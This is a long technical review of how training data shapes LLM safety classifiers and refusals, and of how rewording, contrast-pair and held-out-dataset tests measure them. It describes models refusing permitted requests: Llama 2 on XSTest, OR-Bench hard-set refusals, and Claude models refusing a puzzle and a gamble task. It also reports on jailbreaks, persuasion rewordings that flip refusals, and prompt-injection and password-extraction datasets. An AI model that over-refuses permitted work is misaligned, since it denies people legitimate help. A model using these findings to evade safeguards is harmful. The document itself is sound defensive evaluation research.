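| Training data | Average of five public test sets | WildGuard's own test set |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Without generated disguised requests | 84.6 | 84.4 |
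| Without generated direct requests | 83.6 | 89.8 |
| Without real users' requests | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Without human-written requests | 84.8 | 86.8 |

Removing the tiny amount of real users' requests from the training data lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of natural requests. The average across the five public test sets fell by 2.2 points, or 11 points in total, so ToxicChat accounts for nearly all of the loss.

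OpenAI's moderation filter, which scores only 25.4 on ToxicChat, labeled those 1,888 requests. The improvement therefore probably comes more from training on requests people actually wrote than from accurate labels. But some of the requests came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which, like ToxicChat, includes conversations from the public Vicuna demo. The two datasets may share users and copied jailbreaks, which would make the improvement larger than a developer could expect on another service.

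Generated data was useful too. Removing the direct generated requests lowered performance on the public test sets by 2.5 points, more than removing either source of human text did. However, there were also far more of these requests than examples from either human source.

Nandwana and colleagues found a much larger effect with their guard for Roblox. When they left generated data out of training, the guard's F1 on the company's own test fell from 79.6 to 20.3. Staff wrote the attacks in that test by hand and policy experts labelled the answers, so what the guard learned from generated examples carried over to human-written ones.

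However, the generated data was also the only training data built around Roblox's policy. Of the 892 violations in the test, 245 concern political figures, sensitive real-world events or attempts to direct users off the platform, which few general safety datasets label as violations. Removing the data therefore removed much of the training on the policy as well as the wording. But scores also fell on OpenAI's moderation test set, which doesn't use Roblox's categories, so the missing policy training is probably not the whole explanation.

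Developers' descriptions of their data can make these comparisons harder. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its team used a language model to generate text for 1.14% of the training rows. That figure excludes text that others generated, and the report classifies WildGuardMix, WildGuard's dataset, as "real". Removing the "real" data from such a training set would also remove a lot of generated text.

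### What harmless lookalikes add

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the same research group as WildGuard, describes WildJailbreak, the generated dataset whose disguised requests use tricks from real jailbreak attempts. It contains four types of request: direct harmful, disguised harmful, direct harmless and disguised harmless. To test combinations of these types on a chat model, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions, either alone or with up to 50,000 examples of each type.

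| Safety data | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused | Human-written jailbreaks answered | Safe XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Direct only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% | 6.4% |
| Disguised only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% | 6.8% |

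The disguised requests in this table come from the same generator as the training data, while the human-written jailbreaks come from a separate collection, Do Anything Now. After training on harmful requests alone, the model refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests. Gupta and colleagues found a similar result in their experiment with jailbreak-style data.

The model trained only on harmful requests also answered 36.7% of the human-written jailbreaks, compared with 14.0% for the model that had seen harmless examples too. In the worked example of the frame, adding harmless requests in the frame reduced only false refusals. A model trained on harmful requests alone may learn to recognise this generator's style of disguise, which doesn't help with jailbreaks written in another style. When harmless requests in the same style are included, the model can't separate the two by style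 during training and has to rely more on content. The harmful-only model presumably also had half as many safety examples, which could explain some of the difference.

Training on direct requests taught the model little about disguised ones, and it still answered 57.5% of the disguised harmful requests. If the training had simply connected refusal to an existing concept of harm, more of what the model learned should have carried over, although disguises also make harm harder to recognise.

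None of these mixtures had much effect on XSTest. The large number of general instructions may be the reason, since Kim and Kim saw far higher refusal rates with only 1,024 of them.

Choi and colleagues noticed a similar dependence on style in guard models. Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard detected some harmful specialist requests more often when a jailbreak method disguised them. The researchers suspect the guards missed the harm in the technical language but recognised the form of the attack.

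### What production traffic added to OpenAI's filter

The best-documented case of a developer adding its own production traffic to its training data is OpenAI's moderation filter, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Violations were so rare that random sampling would have wasted most of the labelling effort. In one sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm.

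The team therefore used the current version of the filter to score a large random sample of traffic. They selected some texts at random, some with high scores and some for which the filter's predictions were least certain. People labelled these texts, and the team retrained the filter and repeated the process. In an experiment, about 40% of the texts selected this way had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

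The team compared data sources by training a filter on public data, then adding synthetic examples, then adding labelled production data. They tested each version on production traffic and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 for a filter that ranks every violation above every harmless text, and it doesn't depend on the operator's cut-off.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Average of eight categories |
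|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.385 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.458 |
| Plus 60,000 production texts | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.713 |

The synthetic set included templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which the team filled with either a group of people or an object. Such a sentence is hateful about a group but harmless about a "black blanket", so the filter can't rely on the negative word or the colour alone. The team believes these contrast pairs explain the improvement on hate. Production data then brought a much larger improvement, although it had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test.

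More generated data wasn't always better. The team generated two examples for every labelled one they had and took most of the labels from the generation instructions, so a text counted as a violation if the prompt had asked for one. Adding this data made the filter worse, probably because many labels were wrong. Developers often label templated requests the same way, which is riskier if nobody checks the results.

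Unlabelled traffic was surprisingly useful. In another version, the team added 100,000 unlabelled production texts to the training data. An extra component measured how much the filter's internal representations of public and production texts differed, and training penalised that difference. The penalty is meant to reduce the divergence *d* in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

With public labels only, the penalty raised the average from 0.385 to 0.532, more than the 69,000 labelled synthetic texts did. The synthetic texts were still better for hate, at 0.551 compared with 0.491. With labelled production data added, the penalty raised the average only from 0.713 to 0.728.

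The team also found that the filter could learn several shortcuts from its training data. An unbalanced training set could make it treat anything of the form "X is hateful" as hateful. The filter also gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

To look for others, they removed words from training texts until the filter's score dropped below a threshold. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the remaining key words were unsafe, so the filter was mostly using relevant words. But someone reporting a threat may use the same words as someone making one, so recognising those words isn't enough to apply the policy.

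### Making generated requests more realistic

Developers with only a small sample of traffic can use it to improve their generated data. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a method from the bank JPMorgan Chase that uses language models in three roles. A generator writes violations based on some harmless real queries and a description of what to block. A discriminator then compares a real text with a generated one, judges which is which from the language alone, and explains its choice.

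An optimiser uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions. It tries to remove features that identified texts as generated and add features that misled the discriminator. The cycle ends at a set limit or when further changes bring little improvement.

The researchers trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on the resulting data to guard two of the bank's applications. One guard had to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to override an application's instructions, and the other off-topic questions. For comparison, they trained the same model on data that a generator produced in one pass. All the test queries were real. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for permitted and prohibited requests.

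| Guard | Test queries | Macro F1, one pass | Macro F1, Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 467 safe, 114 unsafe | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Off-topic questions | 154 safe, 46 unsafe | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The realistic data helped in both cases, but the off-topic guard was still poor. Its accuracy was 76%, slightly below the 77% it would have scored by permitting every query. Its accuracy and macro F1 imply that it caught roughly 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 legitimate ones.

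A guard could also fit the training data just by detecting generated text, because all the real examples are harmless and all the generated ones are harmful. Making the generated text more realistic weakens this shortcut, which may be part of why the method works. The prompt injection guard must have learned more than this shortcut, because a guard that had learned only that would catch almost nothing on the real test queries.

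Lakara and colleagues ran into the same overlap when they tried to improve the discriminator's instructions. After just one revision, the instructions described real text as safe and generated text as harmful. The researchers then kept the original instructions fixed. Adding realistic generated examples of harmless queries would address the problem more directly, much as matched harmless examples reduced false refusals in chat models.

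In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple tried to generate difficult examples instead. They first trained a generator on examples that were hard for a small classifier, used it to produce 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier on them. In later versions, they used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong.

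The first batch raised the classifier's F1 from 0.82 to 0.85 on WildGuard's test set and from 0.84 to 0.87 on HarmBench. On the real requests in ToxicChat, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57, and after two rounds of reinforcement learning it fell to 0.47. The generator had begun to produce mislabelled examples, with harmful text where the label called for harmless text and vice versa. These examples earned a high reward because a correct classifier would be marked wrong on them. But part of the initial drop probably came from an unsuitable cut-off, since the classifier ranked ToxicChat's violations better after the first batch than before it.

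### When human-written data fails too

Human-written training data can also come from an unsuitable source. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a self-harm filter on Reddit posts, labelling posts from a forum about suicide as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. The filter was 97% accurate on held-out posts from the same forums. They then tested it on 20,000 texts from an internal chatbot's logs, including both users' prompts and the model's answers.

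Zhang and Ren describe the result as a high level of false refusal. Only 30% of the log texts that the filter flagged involved self-harm, and this share, the filter's precision, was between 0% and 13% on three smaller sets. But the filter wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless log texts, compared with 1.8% of the harmless Reddit posts. Precision was low mainly because self-harm was rare. The published rates imply that the logs contained 89 texts involving self-harm, of which the filter caught 32, and that it wrongly flagged 74 others. With the error rates from the Reddit test, precision on the logs would have been lower, at about 20%.

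The rate of missed violations, however, rose from 4% on Reddit to 64% on the logs. The filter may have learned to tell the two forums apart by writing habits that seldom appear in conversations with a chatbot. Each label came from a different forum, so the data had the same weakness as Fence's, even though people wrote all of it.

Zhang and Ren also had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The filter then missed 30% of the self-harm posts, up from 4%, while its false alarm rate hardly changed. Some of those misses may have been reasonable, because the paraphrases could leave out relevant details. One paraphrase shown in the paper drops the writer's statement about feeling alone.

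The researchers ran the filter on the logs and had people check what it flagged. They removed duplicates from the false alarms, added the rest to the training data as a third, "neutral" class, and trained a new version. On the 20,000 log texts, false alarms fell from 74 to 18 and missed violations from 57 to 6. The added examples were all harmless, so the drop in missed violations suggests that they weakened a shortcut, as the harmless lookalikes may have done in WildJailbreak. However, the added examples came from the same logs as the test texts, so the filter might improve less on another chatbot's traffic.

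## Rewording tests: the same request in other words

Anyone who can use a finished model can change the wording of a request and check whether the model's decision to comply or refuse changes. This doesn't require retraining the model, which few people outside the company can do. The model's decision should stay the same when the new wording leaves the correct decision unchanged (a rewording) and reverse when the new wording reverses the correct decision (a contrast pair).

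Under the earlier policy on opening locks, a model should answer both "How do I open my filing cabinet without the key?" and "lost the key to my filing cabinet, any way in??" If it refuses only one, it is reacting to the wording. The model should refuse if the user changes "my" to "my colleague's" and adds "without her finding out". If its decision is the same before and after these changes, it isn't taking into account who owns the cabinet or that the user wants to open it secretly.

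Rewordings and contrast pairs catch different faults. The table shows both applied to rules from the earlier worked example, where every harmful training request began with "Give me step-by-step instructions for".

| Rule the model follows | When a tester rewords a harmful request to remove the frame | On a contrast pair inside the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Still refuses | One of two right |
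| Refuse if the frame appears | Answers | One of two right |
| Refuse if the frame appears and the request is harmful | Answers | Both right |
| Refuse if the request is harmful | Still refuses | Both right |

If a tester only reworded harmful requests, a model that refuses everything would pass. Contrast pairs would catch that model, but if every pair used the template, a model that refuses only harmful requests written in the template would still pass.

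### Scoring pairs instead of single requests

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed this kind of test for language models in general. They edited items from ten existing datasets by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. One item pairs a photograph with a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other, and changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. The rest of the sentence stays the same, including any accidental clues, so a model that relies on those clues gives the same answer twice. Leading models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals.

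Gardner and colleagues also suggested a stricter score, contrast consistency, which counts a set of related items as correct only if the model gets all of them right. Suppose a model faces 200 contrast pairs, each with one prohibited and one permitted request, and it wrongly answers 20 prohibited requests and wrongly refuses 20 permitted ones. Its average accuracy is 90%. Its contrast consistency is 80% if those 40 errors fall in 40 different pairs, and 90% if they fall in the same 20 pairs.

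The two cases also need different repairs. In the case with 40 faulty pairs, the model made the same decision on both requests in each faulty pair, so the decisive words had no effect. In the case with 20 faulty pairs, the model responded to the edit but in the wrong direction, so a developer should first check whether someone swapped the labels. A model that never responds to the edits scores 50% on single requests and 0% on pairs.

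A poor score shows that the refusal boundary is in the wrong place near those items, but a good score proves much less because nobody can write every possible edit, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. They advise against looking at a model's output while writing the edits, since this tailors the test to that model's weaknesses.

### XSTest

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to refusals. They wrote 25 safe questions for each of ten patterns, using GPT-4 and online dictionaries to help find suitable words. One pattern uses words with a second, harmless meaning, as in buying a can of coke. Another puts violence in a harmless setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. The researchers then made small edits to the safe questions to create unsafe counterparts, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person.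 The test has fewer unsafe questions than safe ones because some unsafe questions match two safe ones.

Three of the researchers read every response. The table shows full refusals and the separation, which is the refusal rate on prohibited requests minus the rate on permitted ones. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the conversation.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | Separation |
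|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 61.5 points |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 83.5 points |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 points |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 points |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put a dangerous act in a harmless setting. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning the model reacts to a word like "kill" whatever it means in the sentence. They suspect the word appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, but Meta hasn't published that data.

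Current models rarely refuse these questions. In August 2026, Jordan tested six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol, on several public test sets for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe XSTest questions, or roughly one to seven of the 250. The crude keyword matching seen in Llama 2 has therefore largely disappeared, at least on these questions. But the questions have been public for three years, and some developers train on them, as Lu and colleagues did. Röttger and colleagues also describe three of the ten question patterns as contrived, citing examples such as why white grapes shouldn't have kids.

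### OR-Bench

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* as a larger and harder test. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories. Mixtral then rewrote each as five safe requests that other models might still refuse. Its early rewrites tended to set the crime in a film or add the word "legal", so the researchers prohibited both and gave it five good examples.

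Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. If they voted that a request was unsafe, an unmoderated model answered it, and the request went back into the set if the judges found the answer harmless. This produced 80,000 requests. Cui and colleagues selected about 1,000 hard ones that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and added 600 harmful requests to identify models that answer everything.

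OR-Bench tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing safe ones, so most models in 2024 were safer only because they refused more of everything. On its hard set of safe requests, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. The six models that Jordan tested in 2026 refused between 6.2% and 32.8%, and a separate filter blocked a further 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5. On FalseReject, a newer set of safe requests that look harmful, refusals ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%. Models that do almost perfectly on XSTest therefore still refuse many requests that other test sets label safe.

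Some of those refusals may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that the judges accept 96% of safe requests and 16% of harmful ones. If 10% of the rewritten requests were still harmful, which the researchers consider an upper limit, 1.8% of the accepted requests, or about 1,450 of the 80,000, would be harmful. Models tend to refuse harmful requests, so the hard set of 1,000, chosen from requests that models refused, would contain a higher share of these labelling errors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a manually filtered set of 962 OR-Bench requests instead, so scores from different papers may not cover the same requests.

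Selection can also distort a test in the other direction, by hiding failures. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built sets of four matched requests from shared templates and kept the 213 sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended. This suits their purpose of studying what happens inside a model when it refuses. But anyone who used these sets to test the same models for brittleness would find none, because the researchers had already removed the sets on which a model failed.

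### SORRY-Bench

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models help with unsafe requests. The researchers collected ten such requests for each of 44 topics, partly from ten earlier datasets, and rewrote them all as commands. They then produced 20 variations of each of the 440 requests, or 8,800 in total, using different writing styles, persuasion techniques, codes such as Morse, and other languages. A small language model trained on human judgements decided whether each response gave substantial help.

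The table gives the lowest and highest change among eight models from 2023 and 2024.

| Variation | Change in the share of unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −13 to +2 points |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 points |
| Slang | −11 to +12 points |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 to +14 points |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 points |
| Five persuasion techniques | 0 to +67 points |

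Turning a command into a question never raised the share of requests answered by more than two points. This counts against the simplest worry about templates, that a model trained on commands fails to recognise a harmful question. Technical vocabulary led all eight models to answer more requests, which fits Choi and colleagues' findings on specialist requests. Persuasion techniques had by far the largest effect, but they add new content, such as an expert's endorsement, so they resemble attacks more than ordinary rewording.

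These figures are net changes, so they can be small even when many decisions change. Misspellings raised Llama-3-70B's rate by one point, or about four requests in 440. The model may have changed only four decisions, or it may have answered 40 requests it had refused before and refused 36 it had answered. Distinguishing these cases requires counting the changed decisions request by request.

With more recent models, false refusals can still depend heavily on how a request is presented. *EnigmaForge* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal wording but accepted some of the prose versions. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), models choose between a sure option and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option did, although Opus 5 had refused none. In both cases, filters around the models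 seem to have caused the refusals, and the refusals came without useful explanations. Neither task is an ordinary user request.

### Testing a developer's own claims

Developers publish system cards, which describe how a model behaved in testing and how it should behave in use. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues used the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications to test against.

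Software extracted 178 candidate statements about self-harm, violence and bias. Three researchers read them and found 56 actual claims about the models, 29 of which outsiders could test by sending requests. The rest mostly concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. The researchers then chose 97 SORRY-Bench requests that a model should refuse and decided which claims each one tested. These seed requests covered 17 of the 29 claims. Answering a request that should be refused would contradict only 11 of the 29, and the seeds covered nine of those.

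A program then varied the seeds by swapping words for near-synonyms, adding or deleting adjectives and adverbs, changing "I" to "a person" or the reverse, replacing one social group with another, or paraphrasing the whole request. It could apply several changes in a row. Automatic checks removed variations that were ungrammatical, too far from the seed in meaning or too close to it in wording. The final set had 1,836 variations.

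Claude refused 94 of the 97 original seeds and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers looked for flips, meaning cases where a model refused a seed but answered a variation of it. Three automatic classifiers voted on each response, and people then checked every apparent flip. The counts below combine both models.

| Stage | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Variations of seeds that the model had refused | 3,417 | 100% |
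| Classifiers report that the model answered | 312 | 9.1% |
| People judge that the variation kept the harmful intent | 88 | 2.6% |
| People also judge that the model complied | 19 | 0.6% |

Automatic scoring alone would have overstated the number of flips about sixteenfold. By the human count, both models' refusal boundaries were fairly stable under small changes in wording.

The 19 flips look more serious when grouped by seed. Only 0.6% of variations flipped, but 6.6% of the combinations of model and seed (11 of 167) had at least one flip, because each combination was tested with about 20 variations. A user who keeps rephrasing a request also gets many chances to get a different answer. The flips contradicted six of the nine claims, since Moshood and colleagues count a claim as contradicted after a single flip. A developer could truthfully report 99.4% stability on variations even though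 most of the tested claims have a known exception.

The true number of flips could be higher because people checked only the responses that the classifiers flagged. The study also did not measure false refusals, since it started from prohibited requests and looked only for refusals that disappeared.

### When the meaning changes too

If a rewording changes what the user is asking for, a different decision isn't an error. In the specification study, 89% of a sample of 150 variations kept the seed's harmful intent, but only 28% of the apparent flips clearly did. A model should answer requests that have lost their harmful intent, so these are overrepresented among the flips. If models answered half of the 11% of variations that lost it, this alone would produce a flip rate above 5%, compared with the 0.6% that people confirmed.

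Even a confirmed flip can be debatable. In the researchers' main example, the seed is a request for offensive slurs to use against Black people, and the variation is "Tell them what slurs will be used against asian-american people". Claude refused the seed but answered the variation, and did the same in four repeat runs. But the variation doesn't say that the user wants to use the slurs, and a content moderator might need the same list.

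Jordan deliberately changed the meaning of 265 requests that models had refused at least some of the time. The originals asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and the rewrites asked for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared in 263 cases. Many policies treat an explanation differently from instructions, and the models apparently do as well, so this result is not evidence that the boundary is brittle under rewording.

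Testers can guard against this by having people check that each variation means the same as the original before testing any model on it. The model's response then can't influence the raters, and checking every variation would also catch changes of meaning that don't cause a flip. This is much more work than checking 312 flips, which is presumably why few studies do it.

### When raters disagree

People agree on how to label easy cases. The XSTest researchers gave the same label to 94% to 98% of responses, depending on the model. Moshood and colleagues had more trouble with their apparent flips, where agreement was only 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.46 on whether a refusal was the right test for a given claim.

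The number of flips is uncertain because the raters disagreed on some cases. They couldn't settle whether the rewording had kept the original intent in 65 of the 312 cases, or whether the model had complied in 22 of the 135 responses they then judged. Counting every unresolved case that could still be a flip would raise the total from the 19 confirmed to at most 59, or 1.7% of the variations. Flips would still be uncommon among the flagged responses, but the uncertainty is too large to support a comparison between the two models, with confirmed flips from six seeds for Claude and five for GPT-5.5.

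Rewording tests have an advantage over contrast pairs for borderline requests because raters only have to agree on whether two versions ask for the same thing in the same circumstances. They don't have to agree on whether a model should answer. If the versions match, a model that answers one and refuses the other is wrong at least once. With a contrast pair, raters must agree on the right decision for each request, so testers should separately report the pairs on which raters disagree instead of settling them by majority vote.

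Partial answers cause disagreement too. Llama 2 partly refused another 21.6% of the safe XSTest questions, often by objecting first and then helping.

### Comparing templated and natural requests directly

Most of these test items are themselves templated or machine-written. People wrote the XSTest questions to fit ten patterns. A language model wrote OR-Bench and was told not to use the word "legal", but two of the four examples that the paper highlights contain "legal" or "legally". SORRY-Bench starts from uniform commands, and the specification study used software to alter those commands. Only 66% of the study's sampled variations met the researchers' standard for being understandable. A model that handles all of these well may still fail on a request that a user typed in a hurry and only half explained.

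A crossed design deals with this objection by including natural requests. It combines two comparisons, prohibited with permitted and templated with natural, which gives four groups. Here are invented refusal rates for one model:

| | Templated | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests refused | 98% | 80% |
| Permitted requests refused | 12% | 2% |
| Separation | 86 points | 78 points |

With equal numbers of permitted and prohibited requests, accuracy is 93% on the templated requests and 89% on the natural ones. Missed violations rise from 2% to 20%, but false refusals fall from 12% to 2%, so accuracy drops by only four points. Averaging the results for the two wordings would give refusal rates of 89% for prohibited requests and 7% for permitted ones, which would hide these changes.

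The model refuses 98% of prohibited requests in templated form, so its 80% refusal rate when they are phrased naturally can't simply be a failure to learn the topic. It also refuses 12% of permitted requests in templated form but only 2% when people ask for the same things in their own words, which suggests that templated wording itself makes refusal more likely. If wording had shifted both refusal rates by the same number of percentage points, the gap between them would have stayed the same. Instead, it falls from 86 points to 78, so the model also distinguishes permitted from prohibited requests less well in natural language.

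Part of that fall may come from where the refusal threshold is set. Suppose the model gives each request a harm score and refuses those above the threshold, and that the scores for permitted and prohibited requests follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer lowered the threshold until the model refused 12% of permitted natural requests, it would refuse about 96% of prohibited ones, close to the 98% for templated requests. Most of the fall would then be due to natural requests scoring lower overall. A new threshold could fix that, whereas a model that could no longer tell permitted requests from prohibited ones would need different training data.

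Looking at both sides also changes how models rank. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of three similar protein-design requests: one for a harmless human protein, one for a protein from a dangerous germ, and one for a toxin or other tightly regulated target. Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the largest separation between risk levels, at 79 points, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. The riskiest requests could still be legitimate research, so separation here measures sensitivity to risk more than adherence to a policy. For the same reason, López-Ávila and colleagues report refusals separately for each side of their held-out pairs, with 1,539 requests per side.

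RefusalBench also shows that the wording around a request affects refusal rates. When the researchers tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of requests, refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 points for the three non-Anthropic models tested and by less than seven points for the two Claude models. A crossed test should therefore use the system prompt that the product will have.

The templated and natural requests are hard to match. If the natural violations are milder than the templated ones, the fall from 98% to 80% may reflect the policy rather than the wording. A tester could start with real requests and have people write a templated version of each, keeping exactly the facts the user gave. This is easier than making a template sound natural, and it stops the writer from adding a convenient statement about permission.

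With 100 independent requests in each group, the eight-point difference in separation has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The 18-point drop in refusals of prohibited requests has a standard error of about four points and would be hard to dismiss as chance. Detecting an eight-point loss of separation would require roughly 200 requests per group, including 200 naturally phrased prohibited requests, which are the hardest of the four groups to collect.

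## Testing on data sources the model has never seen

Most researchers can't get the hundreds of natural requests that a crossed test needs, but they can get other people's datasets. In a held-out-source test, researchers train a model on some datasets or generators, then test it on requests from one they left out of training.

### What a random split leaves out

Developers more often split one pool of requests at random into training and test sets. In the worked example of the frame, a random fifth of the pool has about 100 harmful requests, all of which use the frame, and 100 harmless ones, about five of which use it. The rule "refuse if the frame appears" gets about 195 of these 200 right, the same 97.5% as in training. Cross-validation repeats the test on each fifth of the pool in turn, which gives a steadier figure, but the frame is equally common among the harmful requests in every fifth.

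Wang and colleagues found that even a crude classifier, which counted words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on random splits of harmful and ordinary requests, usually above 95%. Their probes did only slightly better on such splits, and they missed most harmful requests from unseen datasets. The probes also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the ordinary instructions in Dolly, another unseen dataset, and 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest.

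### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied held-out testing to 18 public datasets with 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. Fomin ran each sample through a language model, recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a linear classifier on them. Such a classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score.

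Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, then trained the classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every dataset had been left out once. The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

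| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two scores for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points, so one of its figures is probably slightly off.)

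For Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation suggests that the classifier ranks about 4 in every 1,000 pairs the wrong way round. When the test dataset is held out of training, it gets 88 in every 1,000 wrong. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did no better, with an AUROC of 0.910, or about 90 wrong in every 1,000. This suggests that better pretraining alone isn't enough to make a classifier use the right concept.

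Part of the gap may arise because the held-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But an operator who installs a filter on a new service has the same problem, because nobody has labelled that service's traffic to find the right cut-off.

The results also varied widely between datasets. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points when the dataset was left out of training. On InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, the classifier caught 99% of the attacks with activations from Llama-3.1-8B but none with activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

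Most of these datasets concern attacks on AI systems, which are only loosely related to ordinary refusals. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two sets of plain harmful requests, are the most relevant. When Fomin held out each in turn, the Llama-based classifier caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench. It also wrongly flagged 2% of the instructions in OpenOrca and 17% of the business emails from Enron. Reading the activations a few tokens later raised detection on HarmBench to 65%, but cut it from 71% to 29% on a set of malicious emails.

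### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. Some datasets are easy to recognize. In Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, all 10,000 samples are malicious and begin with the same system prompt, which tells the assistant to protect the password. A filter could classify them all correctly by flagging that system prompt, but it would then block every harmless question to an assistant with the same instructions.

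Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their samples correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. The self-harm filter trained on two Reddit forums had the same weakness. In a dataset that is half malicious, recognising the source gives the right label only half the time, so the classifier has to use other information.

Mixing the labels within each dataset is therefore good practice, but it doesn't remove the problem. On five datasets that contain both labels, the average gap between cross-validation and held-out testing was still 12.5 points, although one of the five is 91% malicious.

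A safety classifier may not use the differences that make datasets easy to tell apart. Some of those differences are ones it should use. For example, a set of burglary requests is recognisable partly because it is about burglary, which a safety classifier should detect. To look for overlap with the classifier, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. These accounted for 9.2% of the classifier's weight, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Removing them lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points overall, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on the malicious emails but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, so the same directions apparently carry both misleading clues and useful information.

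### Measuring which features survive

To examine individual clues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than raw activations. Each feature j has a weight w_j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and a weight w_j^(−i) in one trained without dataset i. Its retention is

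r_j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A value near zero means that its weight depends on one dataset, and a negative value means that the feature switches from evidence of an attack to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
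|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to ignore its rules | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9 |
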